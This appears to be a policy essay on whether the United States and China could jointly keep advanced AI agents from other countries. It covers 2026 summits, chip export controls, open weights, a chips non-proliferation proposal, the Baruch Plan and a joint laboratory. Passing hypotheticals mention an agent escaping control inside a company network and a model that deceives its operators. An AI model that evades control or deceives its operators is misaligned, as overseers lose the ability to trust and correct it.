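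China's half of the exchange is the weak point, because Powell thought a rising state could not make a credible promise to show restraint after overtaking its rival. American leaders also feel little pressure to give anything up while they are ahead. A deal that each side could carry out at once, such as supervised use of Mythos in return for an end to specific cyber operations, would depend less on trust. *Before parity* adds that China has more to gain from sabotage the further behind it believes itself to be, which is a reason not to leave it too far behind.

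### What are they afraid of?

Mythos did more than earlier warnings to make Beijing take AI risk seriously. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists' comments, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says Chinese officials at first suspected the Americans of exaggerating Mythos or looking for an excuse to restrict Chinese access. They then began to worry that American companies would build powerful cyber tools, keep China from using them and leave Chinese telephone networks and logistics systems exposed.

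American officials have a similar worry about China. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are already using. In November 2025 Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using its models to run an autonomous espionage campaign.

Each government fears the other most. That gives both a reason to want crisis hotlines, and Lee thinks it gives China a real incentive to support agreed practices on misuse and on keeping cyberattacks from escalating. It does not give them a reason to keep AI from other countries. In the 1960s Washington and Moscow could each name a third country whose bomb it feared, but neither Washington nor Beijing has named one whose AI agents it wants the other's help in stopping.

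The United States and China share some fears about AI itself. Paul Triolo, also writing for DigiChina, thinks Mythos made both governments more worried about biological weapons and about losing control of advanced models. Keeping dangerous models from terrorists and criminals is the closest thing to a shared policy of denial that anyone has suggested. This would fall far short of a condominium, because it would not stop Japan or France from building their own agents.

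By contrast, the United States and China can still name a country that should be denied nuclear weapons. In September, both governments said that Iran must honour its commitment not to develop them.

### Three summits

American and Chinese leaders had little to build on when they took up AI in 2026. Under President Biden the two countries had agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, but their governments had held only one official dialogue on AI, in Switzerland.

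Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first visit to China by an American president in nearly nine years. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) records an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The two governments also agreed to set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. Talks on AI were at an earlier stage. Lee called discussion of an AI safety protocol "worth watching", and Triolo thought the summit had shown the need for a real dialogue on advanced AI. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more positive, crediting the meeting with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two governments.

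The clearest written commitments date from Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed the results in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The seventh item set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two countries' trade negotiators had discussed AI a few days before the visit, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported, and the Chinese commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on the subject.

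*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the version published by the White House, which calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". "Super intelligence" here is only Trump's preferred name for AI in general and does not mean AI far beyond human ability. According to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese list uses "AI".

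Neither government said what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that it was also unclear what notice each side would give the other. If an American company lost control of an agent inside its own network for three hours and then shut it down, officials could not tell from either text whether they should call Beijing.

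The Chinese negotiators apparently knew this. One of them told Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a commentary account run by Chinese state media, that time had been very short and that the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November. The account listed three subjects for that meeting:

1. A common scale of AI risks, including what counts as a major risk and what behaviour by a model counts as a serious loss of control.
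2. Rules for reporting incidents, covering which ones to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if a government fails to report.
3. A wider setting for the talks, so that more countries have a say.

A California state senator, Jerry McNerney, told the same account that federal cooperation might be slow and that California could go first.

On 10 November Bessent described a somewhat different agenda in a speech in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two countries would use the dialogue to share methods for testing advanced models and set up a direct line for warning of serious incidents. Bessent expected the leaders' next meeting to advance the dialogue.

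Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a television interview the next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". His account is the only source for this agreement. The official Chinese report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention it. In that report, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but he did not mention the armed forces. The written declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued the same day did not cover AI.

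Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. Bessent's words leave it unclear whether the understanding covers every military decision or only major operations. A commander who approved two hundred targets in five minutes because a computer had recommended them would be "involved", and an outside government could not tell how carefully the commander had read the list. The understanding may still be useful as a statement of what each government considers reckless, but it would not slow the development of military agents whose actions somebody approves.

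It is unclear whether the two countries held a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. Neither Bessent's interview nor the Chinese report of the Shenzhen meeting mentions one. On 24 November, a caption in an article by Gilad Abiri (2026) in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next round as due that month. Abiri suggested that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The leaders may have counted their own conversation as the November exchange, or officials may have met without announcing it.

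Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump said on 5 December that Xi would come (Interfax, 2026). They will probably spend much of the meeting on the tariff cuts that their countries have been negotiating and on the future of the trade truce, which the two countries extended by only two months in September. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) lists "super intelligence" among the summit's themes, under innovation, but the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (2026) reported in July that Washington was thinning out the summit's agenda.

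This is more contact than the two governments have ever had on AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who sees the working groups and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make the new stability more durable. The two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

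The AI dialogue between the United States and China is still far weaker than the regular American and Soviet talks on proliferation, which outlasted several crises. The AI dialogue grew out of trade talks and depends heavily on two presidents who currently get on well. If the trade truce collapsed, the same officials would have to manage a tariff war and the AI dialogue at once, and either government might suspend the dialogue in protest over tariffs.

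### Chips

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The Trump administration eased the rules and licensed sales of the H200, an Nvidia chip one tier below the company's best. But few of the chips have gone to China, largely because Beijing has been slow to accept them. Lee writes that Chinese AI companies want the computing power, while security officials fear that buying the chips will deepen China's dependence on American technology. In November Bessent confirmed that China had ordered few H200s.

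On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said the H200 would remain the most advanced chip China could buy.

These chip controls are a form of denial, but they target China, which would have to be the other holder. They do not rule out cooperation. Throughout the Cold War, the United States and its allies embargoed exports of computers and other advanced goods to the Soviet Union, even in the years when American and Soviet diplomats were running the nuclear suppliers' group together. But the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons and could build more without American parts. China needs chips to catch up in AI, so the chip controls directly affect the balance that a bargain would have to settle.

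Export controls could become part of such a bargain. Washington might license better chips if they went only to registered data centres that inspectors could visit. China would gain computing power, and the United States would know more about where it was. The offer will appeal less to China as Huawei's chips improve, and Beijing's caution over the H200 suggests it may already prefer slower Chinese chips.

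Embargoes also push some of the chip trade into smuggling. Jensen Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). An inspector who counted only licensed chips would miss the smuggled ones. Counting Chinese-made chips would also require access to Huawei's factories, which the present controls give China no reason to grant.

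### Taiwan

Neither superpower gave up anything it depended on in the bargain over West Germany. A similar exchange over Taiwan is hard to imagine, because Beijing claims the island as its territory and the United States sells it arms.

Taiwan's TSMC also makes the most advanced AI chips. Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS argues in the DigiChina collection that Trump cannot downgrade American support for the island without endangering American AI ambitions. Buying even the H200 would tie China more closely to a supply chain that runs through Taiwan, which may be another reason Beijing is reluctant to buy it. A settlement that gave China control of TSMC's factories could suddenly change the balance in AI. In the German case, by contrast, the two sides could settle the dispute without changing the balance between their arsenals.

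So far the two governments have kept talking by saying little about Taiwan in public. The White House left Taiwan out of its May fact sheet, although the island had reportedly featured prominently in the private talks, according to The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump’s China visit highlights trade deals*. According to the Chinese account, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major setbacks, and Trump said the United States did not support Taiwanese independence.

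Silence about Taiwan may be enough to keep a dialogue going, but the next US arms sale to the island could still upset any larger bargain. China broke off nuclear arms control talks over such sales in 2024. Feifei Hung, also of the Asia Society, worries instead that the United States could trade away Taiwan's security. Trump has used arms sales and security promises as bargaining chips with Beijing, and Taiwan has no seat at the talks where the two powers discuss its future, whereas West Germany had one on NATO's nuclear planning committee.

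### What each government says it wants

In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House set the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and proposed to sell American AI to countries willing to join an American-led alliance. Trump agreed to the incident channel in September but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said dialogue with other countries must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

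China's official position is almost the reverse. In its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the Chinese government declared that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposed using technological monopolies to disrupt the supply chain, and it opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, as a two-member condominium would.

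Beijing has also objected to dominance by either of the two powers. After the September summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that "strategic stability", as China meant it, included treating the two countries as equals and "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage" (Xinhua, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026). Taken literally, that is close to the promise two holders would have to make to each other not to attempt a breakout. But the United States says openly that it wants to stay ahead, and China would give up little by following Wang's principle while it is behind.

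The two governments disagree about the form of any rules as well as their content. Washington is willing to hold bilateral talks with Beijing but does not want them to produce binding limits. Beijing is more willing to discuss rules but wants more countries to take part. A condominium would need binding limits negotiated by the two governments alone, and neither is asking for that.

Official aims can change, as China's did when it joined the nuclear treaty it had once denounced. The principle of equal access to AI suits a country short of chips, and China might hold it less firmly if it caught up. Kratsios's objection to global governance would not, on its face, prevent a private deal between the two governments.

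Nothing the United States and China have published so far reserves AI agents for the two of them or obliges either to keep such agents from a third country. Their September agreement provides for a dialogue and a way to contact each other after an AI incident. It contains no ban on transferring AI agents comparable to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on transferring nuclear weapons.

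## Could two rivals keep AI agents from everyone else?

The United States and China could not keep AI agents from everyone else, because companies in China, France and the United States have already published capable models that anyone can download. If the two countries agreed to ban transfers of agents, they could probably still limit how many agents an outsider can run and keep the newest ones scarce for a while. The ban would be much harder to enforce than the Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on transferring nuclear weapons.

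A government that wants a nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes a large plant. A thief who steals a bomb design still has no material to put in it. Even after producing its first plutonium, India took ten years to carry out its first nuclear test. An AI agent also needs something scarce, the chips that train and run it, but after training its weights are a file. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, which many offices have, the file downloads in a little over two hours.

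### From chip machines to researchers

**Chip-making machines** are the scarcest item in the supply chain. Factories print the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that do this. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers worldwide, according to Belfield (2024) in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The key companies in chip production are all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

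By that count, chips should be easier to deny than nuclear equipment. But both superpowers belonged to the nuclear suppliers' cartel and had goods of their own to withhold, and China is not among the five. Under a condominium, the four besides the United States would be outsiders, so the Dutch and Japanese governments would have to help enforce a ban on themselves. They have restricted sales to China partly because they share American worries about it, but The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* still describes them as unwilling participants who resist some of the American rules.

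**Advanced chips** come mostly from American designers, especially Nvidia, and from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. The American government can therefore block most sales. Belfield and co-authors estimated that roughly one in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip, so controls on them need not affect phones or cars. China would have to stop Huawei from selling to the countries that Nvidia had refused. Huawei would lose few sales today, because it cannot make enough chips for Chinese customers, but it would lose more as its output grows.

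**Data centres** are controlled by the host government and the owner, often an American company. The American rule of November 2026 added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. The aim was to stop chips from reaching China, but the same approach would suit a condominium, since a country could host the chips while an American company kept control of them.

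The companies that train AI models own the weights and guard them poorly by military standards. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes company security as unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state, but suggests that a state that steals AI secrets might guard them against further theft.

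**Expertise** is the hardest to control. American law has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret by default since 1946, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites this as a precedent for AI research. But AI researchers have published much of what they know, and they move between employers and countries. China has begun to restrict foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies, which may slow the spread of new methods but cannot make the published ones secret.

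### Open weights

A model has open weights if its developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run it. Most Chinese laboratories do this, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026), and the best open models are Chinese. In late October the French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter model Large 4, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

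Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it presents as an American alternative to the Chinese models. Outsiders who can only download models give up some capability, but a programmer can still turn those models into useful agents.

Nobody can take back a published model, so the holders could only stop the release of better ones, and Beijing has considered doing so. In the summer of 2026, its commerce ministry discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including more open versions, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Chinese legal experts had suggested in May that developers should only have to register basic open-source tools, but should submit more advanced ones to a security review and keep the most sensitive models private or inside China.

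The draft export rules that China published on 16 October are milder. They exempt any technology that developers have already made public and simplify licences for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Even a complete Chinese and American ban would not cover Mistral, France's leading AI company. France refused to sign the nuclear treaty for twenty-four years, and it would have at least as much reason to refuse to restrict Mistral.

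### Exports and partners

Rivalry led both superpowers to share nuclear technology with other countries in the 1950s, and it gives the United States and China the same reason to export AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which announced the November chip rule, also commits the United States to promoting "the global adoption of American technology". Chinese companies have won many foreign users with low prices and open models.

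To deny agents to everyone else, Washington would have to refuse them to Japan and Britain, whose armed forces work closely with its own. It would also have to stop Amazon and others from competing with Chinese open models, which keeps foreign developers using American technology. Beijing would have to abandon its declared principle that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and give up the openness that made its companies known abroad. The Americans would still have more chips to rent out.

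The United States and China have each started to withhold some of their own AI, which is a better sign for joint control than anything in their joint statements. In June the United States briefly barred all foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. China's draft export controls, issued in October, cover 23 AI technologies. They would ban exports of agents that serve national defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work, and of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). China's commerce ministry wants to prevent loss of control and "improper proliferation", according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026).

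Each of the two superpowers had also been reluctant to give away the bomb before they agreed on a treaty. But the Chinese draft does not restrict access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A bank in Jakarta could still use a Chinese agent if it ran on a server that a Chinese company controlled. This distinction between possessing a model and using it differs from Drexler's, which was between agents and bounded services.

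Neither government has offered to restrain its exports if the other does the same. The United States may value its lead too much to share a monopoly with China. In May, Bessent said the two could talk because the United States was "in the lead" (CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026)). Before the September summit, he did speak of more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" (Sedensky (2026), *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*), which sounds more like an arrangement limited to the two countries.

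Renting out agents would be a compromise between selling them and withholding them. The holder could watch how customers used its agents, refuse dangerous requests and cut off anyone who broke the rules. Renting is easier to police than selling. The seller of a reactor can threaten to stop supplying fuel, but a seller who has handed over a model's weights has nothing left to withhold, except perhaps updates.

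### How outsiders could respond

An excluded country's simplest response is to ask both holders for an offer. Suppose Brazil wants to rent 100,000 agents to run its tax and health services. Washington agrees, but insists on keeping records of everything the agents do. Brazilian officials tell Beijing, which offers to rent out its agents without keeping records. Washington then relaxes its terms, and within a few years neither holder knows what the agents it rents out are doing. India and Romania got nuclear technology in much this way. The holders could prevent this by agreeing on common terms, but each would have to trust the other not to offer a favoured customer better terms in private.

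Outsiders could also pool their resources. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for this. Twenty-nine specialists wrote it, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and a former chief scientific adviser to the Indian government. The plan is for "bridge powers", countries with real AI talent and industry but too few resources to keep up with the leaders alone. If such a country adopts American or Chinese systems, their owners can copy its data, withhold the best abilities or cut it off. If it avoids those systems, it falls behind economically and militarily.

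Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so countries that share the bill can each have a model that none could afford alone. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the computing cluster for it will cost more than $20 billion. They propose a few shared research centres that would spread computing over several countries and give members rights to the models in return for money, chips, data or staff. The European Union is already planning five large AI computing sites, each with more than 100,000 specialised chips, by 2027.

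They also count on attracting scientists. They say 87 of the hundred most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who left those countries long ago for American companies and may not want to return.

The plan depends most on chips. By the count Abecassis and colleagues use, the United States had computing power equal to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, while China had 231,000 and the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 combined. Abecassis and colleagues concede that their plan assumes continued access to advanced hardware, much of it from American companies. A condominium would exist largely to take that access away, so the bridge powers have good reason to buy chips while they still can. Serious talk of a condominium might therefore speed up the project it was meant to prevent.

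Europe is the most plausible third power. It has money, researchers and Mistral, and it could threaten to stop servicing ASML's chipmaking machines, which would soon hurt the factories that make American chips. But the machines contain American parts, and most European governments depend on American troops, so they would make this threat only in a desperate quarrel.

India has fewer AI chips but more bargaining power. The United States won India an exception to the nuclear export rules in 2008 and would be tempted to seek a similar one for AI agents. China might then want an exception for Pakistan.

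Russia lacks the chips to lead in AI, so it is more likely to rent Chinese agents, run open models or steal what it needs. But it has too many nuclear weapons for either holder to coerce it, and China has little wish to alienate a partner that is useful against the United States. The holders would probably have to bribe Russia to stay out, perhaps with access to some of their agents.

### Companies

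Governments owned the nuclear weapons they promised not to transfer, but private companies own most of the leading AI models. A bargain between governments would therefore have to bind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek, as well as future start-ups.

In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly a state can cut off access to AI models. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners, including the company's own foreign employees, from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not immediately check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government seemed worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the demonstration it had seen uncovered only a few minor flaws, which other public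 models could also find.

Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, calls the order a reversal of American policy. By early July the government had lifted the controls on Fable, after Anthropic added new safeguards. An order that lasts a few weeks is easy to obey, but under a permanent ban American companies would lose most of their foreign customers, and they would lobby every new president and Congress to relax it.

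China has been just as forceful. In April its planners ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, and officials have investigated other start-ups that moved abroad. These cases also show that companies try to escape controls by relocating. Founders who expect tighter rules can leave before they take effect, and joint control by the two rivals would give every ambitious outsider a reason to take those founders in.

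The two powers would also need a rule about who is to blame for a leak. If an engineer in Hangzhou published the weights of a forbidden agent against orders, Washington could not easily tell whether Beijing had lost control of a company or had arranged the leak to help a friendly country. A sensible agreement would make each government responsible for its companies and require it to report a leak at once and help trace the copies. This might limit the dispute but would not recover the weights.

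### A non-proliferation agreement for chips

The most developed proposal for denial therefore concentrates on hardware. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, calls it the Secure Chips Agreement and models it on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that make advanced AI chips would sell them in large quantities only to countries that follow common safety rules. An international AI agency would help write the rules and check compliance, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. Belfield would build the system in four steps:

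1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and sellers report every transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to begin: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Sellers keep a record of everyone who has held the chips, and auditors make random checks.
3. New chips carry security features that could show their location, limit their connections to other chips or let someone disable them remotely.
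4. Members stop selling large numbers of advanced chips to countries that have not joined the agency.

The agreement could work even if outsiders kept the chips they already have. Newer chips are so much better that a country cut off from them would fall behind within a few years, though it could still run its existing agents on its old chips.

Under a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), members would normally approve sales of AI chips to one another and refuse them to everyone else. They would also restrict chip-making machines, and a council could cap yearly production of AI chips so that no member could stockpile enough to break out of the agreement.

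Belfield acknowledges that controls encourage smuggling, home-grown chips and methods that need less computing power. In 2024 Belfield thought smuggling was fairly small, but that may have been too optimistic. According to a report summarised by EconoTimes in *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached Chinese companies through a single network. At a rough price of $30,000 each, that would be 250,000 chips, more than three times the total for the six G7 countries. Countries that supply the industry can also retaliate, as China did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths and other critical minerals.

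The proposal also assumes that better AI will keep needing more computing power. Belfield says the proposal would be much less attractive if new algorithms, or training distributed across many sites, ended that trend.

A condominium would also have to change the agreement's purpose. Belfield wants to reward good conduct, so a country that is refused chips can get them later by following the rules. The two holders would refuse agents to Canada however carefully it behaved. Belfield also expects China to stay outside, since the system grew out of controls aimed at China. A condominium would need China to join a cartel built to hold it back, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to stay in it after it stopped rewarding them.

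### Scarcity and delay

Temporary denial can still be useful. The most capable agents may need so much computing power that few outsiders can train them or run them in large numbers, even if weaker agents are widely available.

Suppose a server with eight advanced chips can run fifty agents at once. For an outsider, running ten thousand agents would take 1,600 chips, which a rich company might buy on the black market, but running a million would take 160,000. Limits on chips might therefore stop a middle-sized country from automating its AI research while doing little to stop a criminal gang that needs only twenty agents. Washington and Beijing agree most readily on keeping dangerous AI from criminals and terrorists, but limits on chips are least effective for that purpose.

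Training costs could delay outsiders too. Suppose the cost of matching the $6.6 billion model projected for 2028 fell by two-thirds each year as methods and chips improved. A coalition with $2 billion could match it after about thirteen months, a country with $250 million after three years, and a group with $1 million after eight. But if any company published the weights of an equally good model after six months, everyone would have to wait only six months.

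A short delay can still be valuable because it gives defenders time to repair their software, as the restricted release of Mythos did. The holders could likewise keep each new generation of agents to themselves for a year or two before sharing it. Outsiders would have less reason to defy a ban they knew would end. France and Japan would still object to always being a generation behind, and the holders would also have to persuade Mistral, or its government, to wait.

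## Would one shared project hold better than two national ones?

A single US–Chinese AI project would be safer than two national ones only if no outside project could overtake it. To guarantee that, both governments would have to close or tightly limit their national laboratories and let each other verify that they had done so. Governments discussed a similar idea for atomic energy in 1946, but the talks deadlocked within six months.

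### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the State Department asked a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer how the world might control them. Their answer, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, concluded that using inspectors to enforce a ban on bombs "holds no promise of adequate security". Making fuel for a power station involves many of the same steps as making material for a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess what a government intended.

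The consultants wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the dangerous parts of the industry. It would run the uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material, and it alone could study atomic explosives. Countries could keep research reactors, as well as power stations that used fuel treated to make it useless for bombs (a treatment that later proved impossible). Anyone other than the Authority who opened a uranium mine would break the rules, whatever the ore was for.

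*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also planned for the Authority's collapse. The Authority's guards could never defend a plant against the country around it, so the report proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among many countries. If a government seized those on its own soil, its rivals would have similar ones on theirs. That government would also need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war.

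A joint AI laboratory would rest on the same idea as this proposal, that rivals are safer owning a dangerous technology together than watching each other develop it. The proposal was not for a condominium, though, since no country would have kept the bomb.

Bernard Baruch presented the American version to the United Nations on 14 June. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded swift punishment for violators and said that no great power should be able to protect them with its Security Council veto. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed to ban the bomb, destroy all existing bombs within three months and keep the veto.

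The two sides could not agree on who should go first. Baruch wanted the United States to give up its bombs only once the control system was working, but he wanted the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium resources at the start. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could learn Soviet secrets and then abandon the plan without losing much. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, made the same objection at the time. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to play. The sequence Gromyko proposed was no fairer, since the Americans would have disarmed before they could be sure that nobody else was building a bomb.

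Baruch also wanted inspectors to have free access, which Stalin opposed. Inspectors could have shown the United States what to bomb. The Soviet position softened a little in the autumn, after a scientific adviser warned that the delegation seemed to oppose all verification. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* records that in November Stalin approved a call for permanent inspection bodies. These bodies would have worked within the Security Council system, however, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In later talks Soviet diplomats offered only periodic visits to declared plants.

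Baruch fought hardest over the veto, though it was probably the least important issue. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that only the threat of war could have stopped a great power determined to cheat, however the Security Council voted. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Council kept the plan from going further.

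Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe think agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as two equally strong powers. The United States and China are much closer to equality in AI than the superpowers were in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb.

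### A joint laboratory

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the United States and China together create the world's best AI laboratory. Simon Goldstein is a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib teaches law at the University of Houston.

They reject disarmament because AI has too many peaceful uses. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on hospitals, but one that gives up advanced AI also gives up new medicines and a great deal of wealth. Unlike a missile, an AI model can be copied for almost nothing, and its owner keeps the original. If the leading country always handed over its newest model, the other would catch up at once and neither could win the race. But neither government could trust such a promise, since its rival might hand over an inferior model and keep the best one secret.

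A joint laboratory is meant to solve this problem, because both governments would see the best model being made. They would create it by merging two leading companies, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, and put their public AI investment into it. High pay and the world's largest stock of computing power would attract the best researchers from both countries. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also divide the computing power for running models about equally, since a country that could run only one ten-thousandth as many copies as its rival would gain little from having the same model.

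If this worked, neither government would need to race to avoid falling behind. A government that still wanted a decisive advantage would have to outdo a laboratory that employed many of its own best scientists, while its rival went on receiving everything the laboratory made. It would be less likely to succeed than in a race between two national programmes, and so less tempted to try. Goldstein and Salib add that researchers who are not racing can spend more time making sure they can control their AI.

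Dividing computing power equally would be hard to negotiate. If the two countries split all the chips in Abecassis and colleagues' count (the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s against 231,000), each would get 655,000, and the United States would give up nearly two-fifths of its chips. If they split only the laboratory's chips, the United States could still run far more copies on its other chips.

### Copying and leaving

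Either government could leave the project and keep the model without stealing anything, because the laboratory would already have given it a version to run. If Beijing withdrew its researchers, both countries would still have the model the next day. Oppenheimer's group expected a year's warning between the seizure of a nuclear plant and the production of a useful number of bombs, but there might be no warning if a government left the AI project.

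But leaving would not in itself put either side ahead, because both would have the same model. The consultants counted on the same kind of balance when they proposed spreading atomic plants around the world. The danger is that one partner has kept something back, such as extra chips or a training method.

A successful joint laboratory would also make the two countries nearly equal, and in Gan's model a pause is hardest to keep when rivals are nearly equal. The laboratory might hold better than a pause, because a country that cheated would have to overtake models that were still improving.

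The partners could discourage each other from leaving by keeping the weights in a few jointly guarded data centres and letting each country use the models remotely. A government that left would lose access unless it seized the data centre on its territory. With matching sites in both countries, a seizure would not give either side a monopoly, but each could still run the models without the other.

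### Who decides?

Two equal partners would each have a veto over anything that needed joint approval. Suppose tests showed that a new model sometimes deceived its operators, and the American directors wanted six more months of work while the Chinese directors wanted to release it. Deadlock would delay the release, which might be safer but would favour whichever country had the better national models to use in the meantime.

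Goldstein and Salib do not say who would decide how governments could use the models. Since each country would have its own version, each could presumably use it however it wanted, including to plan a war over Taiwan. The laboratory might preserve the balance of power while making both countries' armed forces much more dangerous.

A condominium would also need a rule against passing the models on. The United States might want to give its version to Japan, and China might want to give its version to Russia. The partners could agree to get each other's consent before every transfer, but once each had the weights, either could pass them on without it. Goldstein and Salib are trying to end a race between two countries, and they offer no plan for keeping AI from the rest.

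A quarrel over Taiwan could end the project quickly. If the United States froze Chinese assets, it would have to decide what to do with China's share of the laboratory's money and chips. Researchers working in the other country might be unable to go home. The prospect of losing so much might make both governments more careful in a crisis, but it would also give each a reason to prepare a national replacement in secret.

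### What happens to the national laboratories?

Goldstein and Salib propose merging two companies but do not say that the others must close. Their argument depends on the joint laboratory staying ahead. If Google and Alibaba continued on their own, one of them might overtake it, and each government would suspect the other of helping its national champion. A government could also run a hidden national programme that drew on all the laboratory's discoveries and shared nothing in return.

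Baruch's Authority would have had a stronger position because it was supposed to both lead the world in atomic research and have a monopoly on dangerous work. An equivalent rule for AI would bar anyone outside the shared laboratory from training a model above a certain size. Inspectors who found a training run above that limit elsewhere could treat it as a violation without working out what it was for.

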